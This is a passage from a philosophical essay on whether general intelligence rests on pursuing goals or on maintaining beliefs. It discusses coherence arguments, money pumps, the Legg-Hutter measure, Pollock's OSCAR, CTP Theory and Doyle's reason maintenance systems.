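- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* is at least as good as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*.
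- **Independence:** if the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of *Z*.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and another is worse.

We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). The agent doesn't have to store or calculate utilities. The axioms also leave open what the agent values, which fits the orthogonality thesis that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

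### The Legg-Hutter measure

The formula that Legg and Hutter built from their definition is a weighted sum:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
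- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. In one of their games, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two coins will show. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. Suppose this environment takes 10 bits to describe, a version with two-headed coins takes 12, and a perfect record in either earns a total of 1. An agent that always guesses one would earn 0.5 on average with the fair coins and 0 with the others, so the two environments add 0.5/1024,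 or about 0.00049, to its score. An agent that tries other guesses and learns from the results might average 0.48 and 0.95, which would add about 0.00070, a higher total despite slightly worse results with the fair coins.

Legg and Hutter use these weights to reward agents for forming beliefs according to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, there is a formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, but an intelligent person says 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because a different set could rank the same agents differently. The measure is also hard to use in practice because it is only "asymptotically computable", as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation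 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A program can get closer and closer to the true value but can't calculate it exactly.

In this formula, the goal is to maximise reward, and the environment determines what earns it. The agent doesn't need to store a goal. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be any rule for choosing actions, even one that prints the digits of the square root of *e*. They also describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that came to understand this environment perfectly would score no higher than one that did nothing. The goal-centred view can accept this result, but anyone who thinks intelligence consists mainly of having good beliefs will find the measure incomplete.

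### The money pump

These definitions assume that an agent has something to maximise. *Coherence arguments* try to show why it should act as if it did. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will always pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and a dollar:

| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 100 cents |
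| Pays one cent to swap the apple for a cherry | Cherry | 99 cents |
| Pays one cent to swap the cherry for a banana | Banana | 98 cents |
| Pays one cent to swap the banana for an apple | Apple | 97 cents |

The agent has its apple back but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. No utility function over the three fruits fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing to trade) would have been better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

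Many writers on AI safety conclude from such cases that a sufficiently advanced agent will maximise expected utility. They argue that agents that don't do this risk following dominated strategies, which a sufficiently advanced agent would avoid.

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and money pumps rest on assumptions that may be false. He mainly disputes completeness. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. A trader might offer you the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, leaving you a dollar poorer. You could avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option you have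 already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent with this policy can avoid every money pump for completeness, if it knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead.

This shows that an agent can avoid losing money without maximising expected utility. The fruit example still holds, because the agent in it prefers what it gets at each step.

### Shah's objection

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that even a sound coherence argument would not show that intelligent systems pursue goals. Take any agent and suppose we know what it would do in every possible situation. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* an action, and define a utility function:

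U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Whatever an agent does, it maximises some utility function. One such function gives 1 at every step for the action the agent actually takes and less for any other action. Another gives 1 to the entire history that the agent actually produces and 0 to every other history.

Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise some utility function, and nobody can exploit either, but neither seems to be trying to achieve anything. So we can't tell whether a system has goals from being able to describe it as maximising expected utility.

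We can defend the agent with the fruit in the same way. Perhaps it wanted this sequence of apple, cherry, banana and apple, and considered it worth three cents. People who pay to fly to Paris and back also end up where they started with less money, and they may be happy with their holiday. The money pump works only if we assume that the agent cares about which fruit it has, and not about the history of its trades.

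Shah doesn't think this makes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem empty, because it tells an agent how to act if the agent already has probabilities and preferences over outcomes. But someone has to show separately that the agent has such preferences, and it could have excellent beliefs without them. Shah imagines that the twitching robot contains a mechanism that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the robot does. He thinks this robot would be intelligent. He agrees that nobody would build it, but that is a fact about the people who build robots, and we can't infer it from the robot's intelligence.

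### Replies to Shah

One reply is to allow only simple utility functions. Shah himself expects a system that maximises an explicitly stored utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a stored function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. Fernandez makes simplicity part of his test. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or with one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the movement that maximises Shah's function. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate.

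This explains why the twitching robot doesn't seem to have a goal, but it doesn't restore the original argument. We now have to show that a utility function predicts the system well, and we can't infer that from its coherence. Fernandez accepts Shah's logic, and Shah considers the two essays compatible.

Another reply, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), restricts the agent's values to the state of the world at a final time. If an agent cares only about how much fruit and money it has at the end, enjoying the trades can't make up for the lost three cents. The money pump then works again, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have values of this kind, and such values leave out much of what people care about.

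Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah considers only what coherence logically implies, and that coherence could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not on those an observer could invent for it. She imagines an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted this exact sequence, but if it actually wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

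Grace expects such changes to make an agent more goal-directed, because it will stop working against itself. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people remain inconsistent in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence.

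Her argument requires the system to already have something like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds some pressure towards coherence "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". If the twitching robot has no preferences, this pressure cannot affect it. Coherence may therefore help explain how weak or conflicting goals become stronger, but not how a system with only beliefs would acquire goals.

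### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

Grace assumes that an agent will usually want to correct its incoherent preferences, but she isn't sure that, by its own standards, it should. The agent with the fruit lost three cents, which it considers bad, but it also made three trades that it considered worth a cent each. It could avoid the loss by changing its preferences about fruit, but those preferences made the trades look good, and it isn't clear why its preference for keeping the money should count for more.

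An inconsistency can also spread. Suppose an agent is willing to swap an apple for $1, or $1 for an apple, and is equally willing to swap at $2. It can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without objecting to either trade, so by its own standards $1 is as good as $2. If it is also indifferent between $2 and a loaf of bread, the loaf is worth one apple at the $2 price and two apples at the $1 price. The agent can argue equally well that becoming more coherent or less coherent would be an improvement.

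The robot at the locked door also had to choose what to give up, but it could have checked a calendar. It is less clear what the agent could check to decide which of its three fruit preferences to give up.

Grace mentions two other pressures toward coherence, which don't depend on what the agent wants. Its makers may prefer a more coherent design, and coherent agents may outcompete it. After 33 rounds of trading, the agent with the fruit has one cent left, so anyone who paid for the agent has a good reason to fix it. These pressures could explain why most of the agents we meet are fairly coherent, even if an incoherent agent has no reason of its own to change.

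## Arguments that belief maintenance is the core of general intelligence

Arguments for the belief-centred view come partly from the theory of knowledge and partly from debates about AI safety, where writers were usually asking whether an advanced AI must have goals. The four main arguments do not all support the same claim about what the core of general intelligence is.

### One body of beliefs for many goals

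If the robot's owner asks for stamps instead of milk, the robot needs a new plan, but it can keep what it knows about streets, doors and holidays. A poisoner could use most of what a doctor knows about heart drugs. The argument from reuse generalises from such cases:

1. A generally intelligent system can pursue many different goals, including new ones.
2. When its goal changes, it can go on using the same body of beliefs.
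3. Whatever stays useful when the goal changes explains the system's generality.
4. So its beliefs explain its generality.

The orthogonality thesis fits this argument well, because it suggests that a system's particular goal isn't what makes it intelligent.

The second premise is too strong. A doctor who repairs a car can use her habits of checking and discarding beliefs, but few of her medical beliefs. A supporter of the belief-centred view can accept this correction, since the view is about the process of maintaining beliefs.

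The third premise is harder to defend, because the ability to plan also stays useful when goals change. GPS used the same means-ends analysis when its users gave it new rules and targets. By the same reasoning, then, planning could be the core. A defender can reply that planning is largely a way of forming beliefs. To plan a trip to the shop, the robot has to work out what would happen if it took one street or another, and it could do this with the same reasoning it uses for everything else. Pollock built a program on this principle.

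### Pollock's OSCAR

*OSCAR* describes an architecture for a generally intelligent agent that Pollock had running by the early 1990s. This agent is the most developed one built around a general system for revising beliefs.

Pollock starts with the problem of making decisions with limited knowledge. Someone who wants to adopt a kitten can choose one despite knowing nothing about nearly all the kittens in the world. Most planning programs avoid this problem by assuming that they already have every relevant fact. Many also assume a complete set of probabilities, which Pollock considers just as unrealistic. If 300 simple statements can each be true or false, a complete set needs a probability for each of 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is far more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

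An agent this ignorant has to draw conclusions that its evidence makes probable but does not guarantee. OSCAR therefore has built-in rules, for example that things usually have the colours they appear to have. Two kinds of discovery can defeat such a conclusion. If a reliable colleague tells you that a red-looking object isn't red, you have a reason to believe the opposite, which Pollock calls a *rebutting* defeater. If you learn instead that a red light is shining on the object, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, though it may still be red. This is an *undercutting* defeater, and it works much like a node on an OUT-list in Doyle's TMS.

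Doyle's TMS leaves all inference to a separate problem solver, whereas OSCAR constructs its own arguments. It uses first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", and no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows in this logic. OSCAR therefore can't rule out every possible defeater before it accepts a conclusion. It evaluates each conclusion using the arguments it has constructed so far, and revises the evaluation if it later constructs a better argument.

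Suppose the robot believes the shop is open. It also believes that today is 25 December and that 25 December is a holiday, but it hasn't yet put these two beliefs together. When it does, it will withdraw its conclusion about the shop without having learned anything new. Pollock calls this kind of reasoning *doubly defeasible*, because either new information or further thought can overturn it. The agent therefore never completely finishes with a problem, so Pollock wrote OSCAR as an endless loop.

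The other side of the agent is practical cognition, which poses planning problems, evaluates the resulting plans, chooses among them and directs their execution. It sends questions to the reasoner, which returns answers. Suppose the agent has adopted the goal of making a peanut butter sandwich. Practical cognition sends the reasoner the question of what plan would produce one. The reasoner works backwards from that question to simpler ones, and forwards from what the agent perceives, until the two lines of reasoning meet. If the agent doesn't know where the peanut butter is, the reasoner creates a new goal of finding out. Practical cognition then looks for a way to achieve that goal, such as opening the cupboard. Once the agent has seen the jar, the reasoner can complete the plan.

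Pollock had the reasoner construct the plans because a separate planner would need most of the same machinery. It would have to record which beliefs each plan depended on and repair the plan if one of them turned out to be false. OSCAR records its reasons for a plan, as it does for any other conclusion, and can withdraw the plan in the same way.

By Pollock's account, OSCAR proved theorems well. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a large public library of problems for theorem-proving programs, chose 212 of them to compare OSCAR with Otter, one of the strongest such programs. On the same hardware, OSCAR was on average 40 times faster. It proved 16 theorems that Otter failed to prove and missed three that Otter proved. OSCAR's planner also worked, but Pollock describes it as "not particularly impressive", roughly equal to a 1992 planner called UCPOP.

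The contest is weak evidence for the belief-centred view. OSCAR's distinctive ability is to withdraw conclusions, but the contest tested deduction, where a sound proof never has to be withdrawn. The planner is stronger evidence because it shows that one reasoner can handle plans as well as facts, though only at a modest level. Pollock did not claim that OSCAR was a complete agent. It had no sensors or limbs, and he was still working on a planner that would weigh plans by their probabilities and values.

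If OSCAR's design is roughly right, belief revision explains much of why an agent can handle so many kinds of problems. But all the questions that guide OSCAR's reasoner come ultimately from practical cognition, so this doesn't show that goals are secondary.

### Aims that come and go

OSCAR can take up new goals and give up old ones, and so can people. In a single day a doctor may try to cure a patient, find a parking space and beat her brother at chess. One could treat all of these as steps towards some larger goal that never changes, but it is hard to say what that goal would be. The blogger nostalgebraist has questioned the assumption that an advanced AI would have such a fixed goal, partly on the ground that people don't. The argument runs:

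1. People are the best example we have of general intelligence.
2. Human ability consists of tools, such as knowledge and reasoning, that serve many passing aims, with no fixed goal above them.
3. So general intelligence does not require a fixed goal.
4. The tools are what last from one aim to the next, so the core must be among them.

Some would object that people are a poor guide because their minds are only partly organised. According to *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, a practical AI need not be neatly organised around one objective, but a finished superintelligence probably would be. The pressure towards coherence that Grace describes is one way this could happen, since an agent with conflicting aims has a reason to reconcile them.

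Even if intelligent systems eventually settle on a fixed goal, people already prove theorems and work out how to treat unfamiliar diseases without having settled on one. If a fixed goal appears only after a mind is very capable, it can't be what made the mind capable.

The last step of the argument is weaker, because temporary aims are still goals, and a mind with no aims would have no use for its tools. Legg and Hutter's definition is entirely centred on goals, yet it doesn't require a fixed goal either.

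A defender of belief maintenance could answer that people also revise their aims when their beliefs change. A doctor who learns that her favourite treatment does harm will stop wanting to prescribe it. But she stops because she wants her patients to get well, so the new belief changed one aim only because she already had another. The argument therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a fixed goal is the core of intelligence, but the ability to take up a new aim and work out how to achieve it remains as strong a candidate as belief revision.

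### Knowing how without acting

A capable mind with no aims at all would be a more serious problem for the goal-centred view. The usual example is a program that tries to prove or disprove statements from a list of facts. With the right facts, it could prove that knocking on the neighbour's door would get the robot some milk. It would not knock, or do anything else about the milk. The argument from separability generalises this example:

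1. A system could know how to bring about many outcomes without trying to bring about any of them.
2. If it knew enough and reasoned well enough, it would be generally intelligent.
3. It would have beliefs, and ways of maintaining them, but no goals.
4. So general intelligence does not require goals, and its core lies in maintaining beliefs.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions instead of pursuing goals in the world. They present it as a safer alternative to AI agents. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah separates the question of whether an intelligent system must have goals from the question of whether people would leave it without them.

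The premise that the system has no goals is open to challenge. Any list of facts has endlessly many consequences, most of them useless. A program can deduce "the shop is open or it is raining" from "the shop is open", and it could keep adding alternatives forever. Something has to determine which consequences are worth deriving, and a goal seems the obvious candidate.

But the goal can belong to someone else. Sutcliffe chose the theorems for the contest with Otter, and OSCAR could work on them with no goal beyond answering the question it was given. Pollock also argues that goals can't direct all of an agent's reasoning, because practical cognition needs beliefs about the world before it can decide anything. If it had to direct every step of belief formation, the agent could never get started. An agent must therefore have some default way of forming beliefs, which a sophisticated agent can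 later override, as a student does by deciding to answer the easy exam questions first.

This is a good reply, but it only moves the goal from the program to its user. A user who asks the program how to get milk and then follows its advice forms a goal-oriented system with it. The user may also have to collect the evidence. Pollock points out that even answering "What time is it?" may require an agent to act, by looking at a clock.

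Separability also limits the case for the belief-centred view. If a system can keep its beliefs in excellent order without having any goals, then goals do not follow from belief maintenance. A supporter can use the argument to place goals outside the core of intelligence, but can't then claim that belief maintenance is the core because it gives rise to everything else in a mind, including goals.

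### Finding and repairing errors

The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look for mistakes in them. His approach is known as critical rationalism, and some people who hope to build general AI have adopted it. They argue roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create knowledge.
2. A mind creates knowledge by guessing new ideas and rejecting mistaken ones.
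3. It finds mistakes by finding contradictions among its ideas.
4. So general intelligence is the ability to guess new ideas and repair the conflicts among them.

One detailed version is CTP Theory, or "Claim-Theory-Problem Theory", which *CTP Theory* (2019) introduced. *The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020) revises the theory and illustrates it with a cat owner who believes that all calico cats are female. The owner's cat has large patches of white, black and orange, which makes it a calico, but the vet, whom the owner trusts about animals, has said that it is male. The owner can therefore derive both that the cat is female and that it is not.

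In CTP Theory, the mind stores each derived idea with the ideas it came from. It can then trace a contradiction back to the original guesses and remove one of them. Doyle's backtracker works similarly, except that it never removes a premise, while in CTP Theory the mind can give up any idea.

The theory also includes a way to produce new ideas, by blindly varying and combining old ones much as mutation and recombination vary genes. Such guesses could have taken the robot at the locked door beyond the explanations its programmer had listed, but a TMS doesn't generate guesses. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, another work in Popper's tradition, asks which errors a system can't reach while its set of possible hypotheses stays fixed. If the argument works, the core of intelligence includes producing new ideas as well as maintaining existing beliefs.

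A mind that cares only about consistency can remove any contradiction by giving up a belief, even a useful one. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Such a mind could have resolved the conflict by dropping Newton's theory, leaving it with no theory of gravity at all.

*The Current State of CTP Theory* raises this problem and responds by adding *requirements*, which it also suggests calling "desires". Each requirement specifies a kind of idea that the mind needs to have, such as a statement of where Mars is now. The mind accepts a change to its ideas only if the change removes the contradiction and every requirement that was met before is still met. On this account, scientists kept Newton's theory until general relativity could explain everything that Newton's theory had explained.

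Requirements have the direction of fit of a goal, although a defender could say they are not ordinary goals because they are about what the mind believes. If the mind has no idea where Mars is, it changes its ideas to meet the requirement, just as the doctor changed the dose to reach the target weight. The requirement also doesn't ensure that the statement about Mars is true because, as the theory describes it, any position that doesn't contradict the mind's other ideas would do.

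*Computationally Universal Inference Systems as a Model for General Intelligence* (2021) gives a mathematical version of the theory, without requirements. It defines a mind by five things:

- *U* is the set of all ideas the mind could have.
- *S* is the set of ideas it has now.
- *r* is a rule for deriving consequences. It is flexible enough that the mind can change how it reasons by changing its ideas.
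- *c* is a procedure for guessing new ideas.
- *o* is a function that gives the opposite of any idea. If ideas are strings of binary digits, 1101 could mean that 101 is true, and its opposite, 0101, that 101 is false.

At each step, the mind uses *c* to guess an idea *i* and adds it to the others:

*S*<sup>+</sup> = *S* ∪ {*i*}

It then derives everything that follows from *S*<sup>+</sup>. If the results include an idea and its opposite, the mind has to move to a smaller set, *S*′, whose consequences contain no such pair.

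There may be infinitely many consequences, so the mind might never finish checking them. It could instead accept ideas provisionally, as OSCAR does. Choosing *S*′ is a deeper problem. The empty set always qualifies, because it contains no contradictions. *Computationally Universal Inference Systems as a Model for General Intelligence* offers no method for keeping the ideas that explain the most, and calls finding one the most important problem left in the field.

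The cat example shows why this is difficult. The owner could restore consistency by deciding that the vet is unreliable, or that the coat isn't a calico pattern. But a few male cats are calico, so the vet may well be right, and the owner should instead give up the belief that all calico cats are female. Consistency alone doesn't favour that choice over the others.

Freeman, in *From Computation to Coherence*, uses norms to make the choice. On this theory, a system *S* is generally intelligent if and only if it meets three conditions:

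F(*S*) ⇔ I(*S*) ∧ R(*S*) ∧ N(*S*)

I(*S*) means the system interprets new statements in light of earlier ones. R(*S*) means it treats its past statements as commitments, which it must keep, revise or withdraw. N(*S*) means it judges statements by standards it maintains and can change.

Freeman outlines a design in which a graph links every statement to its reasons and to the norm under which the system accepted it. When two statements conflict, the system projects what would follow from keeping each one, picks the more coherent result and records why. For example, if it has asserted that lying is always wrong and later asserts that lying to prevent harm is justified, it settles on the view that lying is generally wrong but may be justified to prevent harm. Deciding that lying is wrong even to prevent harm would have removed the contradiction just as well, so the norms must determine which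 resolution the system chooses.

These norms resemble goals less than the requirements in CTP Theory do. A norm such as preferring the more specific of two rules governs how a system reasons and need not aim at any outcome. But both raise the question of where they come from. Freeman puts the norms in the graph so that the system can justify and revise them. Since the graph has no cycles, tracing a norm back through its reasons must eventually lead to one with no further reason behind it. Those first norms have to come from outside the process of justification, perhaps from the system's designer.

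Freeman's theory is also untested, and it would be hard to test by measuring performance. Freeman accepts that a coherent system might not do best at particular tasks, and that an incoherent one could go on giving fluent answers. The theory thus makes coherence the core of intelligence by definition, and gives no reason to expect that improving a system's coherence would improve its performance more than improving how it chooses and pursues goals would.

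The argument from error correction is the most ambitious of the four, because it is meant to explain a whole mind by how that mind creates ideas and handles contradictions. To succeed, it would also have to explain why some ideas are worth keeping. *The Current State of CTP Theory* leaves open whether a mind could compute its requirements as consequences of its ideas or would need a separate system to create them. If a mind could compute them, some of its desires would follow from its beliefs; otherwise, the theory has to start with both.

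## Arguments that belief maintenance needs goals

CTP Theory added requirements because consistency alone could not determine which ideas a mind should keep. Consistency also doesn't determine which conclusions a system should draw, how much it should believe or what it should find out. For each of these gaps, there is an argument that only a goal can fill it.

A *standard of relevance*, which ranks questions or beliefs by how much they matter, may be enough to fill a gap in belief maintenance. This is less than a goal about the world, which is an outcome outside the system that the system works to bring about, such as milk in the fridge. An encyclopedia editor uses a standard of relevance when she gives gravity more pages than gossip, but she isn't trying to change gravity. If belief maintenance needs only such a standard, a defender of the belief-centred view can count it as part of maintaining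 beliefs.

### Which conclusions to draw

1. Any set of beliefs has endlessly many consequences.
2. A system with limited time can draw only a few of them.
3. Logic does not favour one consequence over another.
4. So something else has to choose, and only a goal can do that.

From just twenty beliefs, a program can derive more than a million further statements by joining them with "and" in different combinations. If the twenty beliefs are consistent, so are all the combinations, and a TMS would accept every one.

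Many formal theories of reasoning avoid the problem by assuming *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Perlis (1994), a computer scientist, notes in *Logic for a Lifetime* that such a reasoner would believe Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. It would also believe every statement if it held one contradiction, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Defenders of the assumption compare it to the ideal gas of physics, a simplification that real cases approach. Perlis replies that it leaves out what reasoners do while changing their minds, which makes up much of common sense.

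Unless a machine is logically omniscient, its stored facts alone don't determine what it knows. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that the conclusions available to guide its actions depend on how much reasoning we expect of it. Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, describe a logic in which every inference takes time and only the conclusions already drawn count. A contradiction can remain among the system's beliefs for a while without doing harm, because the system hasn't yet inferred anything from it. This is more realistic than assuming omniscience, but accounting for the time inferences take doesn't determine which one the system should make next.

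Doyle (1988) argues for the third premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*. He writes that in systems that reason by logic alone, "every conclusion is equally interesting". Probability doesn't help, since "it is raining or it isn't" is certain but almost never worth thinking about. He wanted a reasoner to weigh what each inference would be worth to it.

A question can serve the same purpose, as it did for OSCAR. Philosophers have had a similar debate about people. Gilbert Harman held that we should not clutter our minds with trivialities, and Jane Friedman developed this into the principle that you must not believe something if settling whether it is true would serve none of your interests. If that is right, evidence alone is never enough to make a belief acceptable.

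Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota disagree in *In Defense of Clutter* (2022). Suppose you believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in his umbrella, but you overhear his name on a crowded bus and wonder whether he will take it. Surely you may infer that he will.

In a harder case from Friedman, you have an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building, and she thinks you should not form beliefs about the people going in and out of the station nearby. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues answer that if you did something wrong, you did it earlier, when you started wondering about the people and watching them. Once you had looked, forming a belief took almost no further effort. They suggest that any rule against mental clutter governs which questions to ask, not what to believe.

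This seems right, and it lets the belief-centred view hold that evidence determines the answers. A system could even generate its own questions by investigating whatever seems most likely to expose a contradiction. Under that rule, the doctor would look into the old rib fracture while her patient was still short of breath. We would call this bad judgement because we know what her job is. But the rule does choose among conclusions, so selection requires only a standard of relevance, which need not be a goal about the world.

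### Which belief to give up

When beliefs conflict, there are usually several ways to restore consistency. A system that picks one arbitrarily will sometimes reject a well-tested law to keep a rumour. On this argument, the system therefore needs preferences among revisions, and those preferences come from goals.

Doyle came to accept much of this about his own program. The backtracker in his 1979 TMS used the dependencies among assumptions but not their meanings. *A Model for Deliberation, Action and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) treated reasoning as a kind of action. When beliefs conflict, the program it proposed works out the possible revisions and deliberates about them. The program's values determine how firmly it holds each set of beliefs.

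These values are reasons that can defeat other reasons, not numbers. Doyle imagines a robot opening a door as a woman approaches. Chivalry is a reason to hold the door for her. The thought that she may find chivalry insulting defeats that reason, but ordinary politeness is another reason to hold the door, so the robot does. The program would weigh reasons for giving up a belief in the same way. Doyle had tested parts of the program but not a complete version, which he expected to need computers a thousand times larger.

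By 1988 he was complaining that backtrackers like his own were "as ready to discard eternal truths as they are to discard rumor". He considered giving the program a table with a value for every statement, but preferred to let the agent choose by its own preferences about what to believe. A revision can change those preferences too, so it is unclear which preferences should decide. The agent could rank the possible new states by its current preferences, or it could accept only a state that does at least as well as its rivals by that state's own preferences.

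Suppose the doctor has a patient with an infection. His chart records an allergy to penicillin, and he says he has never had one. She normally trusts both charts and patients, and she has no more reason to doubt one than the other. Giving up either belief makes the rest consistent, and each revision costs her one assumption. The costs of being wrong are very different, though. Here they are in extra days of illness, counting a severe reaction as 100:

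| | He is allergic | He is not allergic |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts the chart and gives another antibiotic | 2 | 2 |
| She trusts the patient and gives penicillin | 100 | 0 |

If the chart and the patient are equally likely to be right, consistency and evidence don't settle which one the doctor should believe, so she has to compare the consequences of being wrong. Trusting the chart loses 2 days, while trusting the patient loses an average of 50. She should give penicillin only if the chance of an allergy is below 2%.

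The belief-centred reply, which follows Pollock's contrast between believing and choosing, is that the harm a mistake would do gives the doctor a reason to choose one drug over another, but not a reason to believe either the chart or the patient. Suppose a clerk compiling allergy statistics reads the same chart and hears the same denial. For him, a mistake in either direction is equally bad. If the harm from mistakes determined what people should believe, he and the doctor should believe different things on the same evidence, which seems wrong.

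When the evidence favors one belief over another, a reasoner can use it to choose a revision without weighing the consequences. Perlis hears a television meteorologist say that the temperature fell to one degree below zero, and believes her. When his four-year-old son tells him that Bill Clinton is six feet eight, he doesn't believe it, because the boy often exaggerates and the news would surely have mentioned a president that tall. Perlis uses the example to argue that a reasoner can't stop reasoning while it revises its beliefs, since it may need almost everything it knows to decide whom to trust. The example also shows that a reasoner can rank beliefs using its other beliefs.

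Doyle would answer that nobody has time to weigh all the evidence. Each morning he packs his car without checking that it works. Let *c* be the effort of packing and starting the car, *C* the much greater effort of checking the engine and everything else, and *p* the probability that the car works. If he assumes that it works and he is wrong, he has wasted *c* and must do the check anyway. Assuming is the better policy when

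*pC* > *c*

If packing takes two minutes and checking takes an hour, he should assume that the car works as long as the chance is better than one in thirty. At one in ten he should still pack the car, even though he should believe it is probably broken. So he can use this calculation to decide what to do before he knows whether the car works, and the best choice can be to act on an assumption that the evidence is against.

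Letting usefulness settle what to believe leads to Pascal's wager, which Doyle also discusses. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, so belief has infinite expected utility however weak the evidence is, unless God's existence is impossible. Doyle doesn't want usefulness alone to decide, and calls it wishful thinking to assume something purely because it would be useful.

A system can better decide how much effort to spend on repairs by weighing the resources they use against their expected benefit. In *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, Doyle (1994) called essentially all the choices of earlier systems irrational because those systems had no information about which choices were better. His new system stores the reasons for its beliefs and plans but ignores them until it receives an instruction to revise. It then revises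 only as far as the expected benefit justifies. It also divides its beliefs into regions, each of which can be internally consistent while contradicting the others.

In one of Doyle's examples, factory planners arrange to send parts from San Diego to Los Angeles, where workers will put them on a plane to Detroit. If San Diego has problems, the planners can send similar parts from San Francisco instead. As long as the right shipping orders travel with the parts, nobody needs to tell Los Angeles in advance. The workers there go on believing the parts are coming from San Diego, and this does no harm. If the planners change the origin three times, telling Los Angeles each time would waste effort.

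Here a goal about the world, getting parts to Detroit, determines which false beliefs are worth correcting. But a system that only answered questions would also have limited time, so it too would have to choose which errors to correct. It could leave an error alone if no question it was likely to be asked depended on it. A system with limited time therefore needs some measure of which errors matter, but that measure need not come from a plan to change anything.

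### Believing almost nothing

The triviality argument is that a system can be consistent without being intelligent. An empty mind is consistent, as the mathematical version of CTP Theory allows, and a mind that ignores new evidence never encounters new conflicts. On this argument, a system also needs a goal, which gives it a reason to have beliefs and to risk finding them wrong. The dark-room objection is a similar worry about theories on which agents act to avoid surprise.

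Doyle's 1988 report gives a precise version of the problem. If a system intends to adopt a certain belief, and its next state only has to contain that belief, it can succeed by forgetting everything else. The AGM principle of minimal loss rules this out, but the system could still keep all its beliefs and stop making observations. Anderson and Perlis think this would be a loss, because contradictions point to problems that need attention. But a system with no use for the truth would have no reason to look for contradictions.

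Defenders of the belief-centred view can reply that they never asked for consistency alone. Beliefs should also be accurate, and there should be a lot of them. Accuracy without breadth is no help, as a common measure called the Brier score shows. If a system gives a statement the probability *p*, its penalty is

(*p* − *t*)<sup>2</sup>

where *t* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose our robot answers ten yes-or-no questions about the neighbourhood, is 90% confident each time and gets nine right. It has nine penalties of 0.01 and one of 0.81, an average of 0.09. Another robot has only one belief, that the shop is either open or not open, and it is certain of it. Its penalty is 0, so it has the better score.

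If both robots must answer all ten questions, the second, which has no idea, gives each answer a probability of 50% and has an average penalty of 0.25. The robot that knows the neighbourhood now wins, but only because somebody drew up a list of questions. The list can't contain every truth, because there are endlessly many and most are as pointless as the million "and" statements. A measure of good belief therefore has to weight questions, just as Legg and Hutter had to weight environments for their measure of intelligence.

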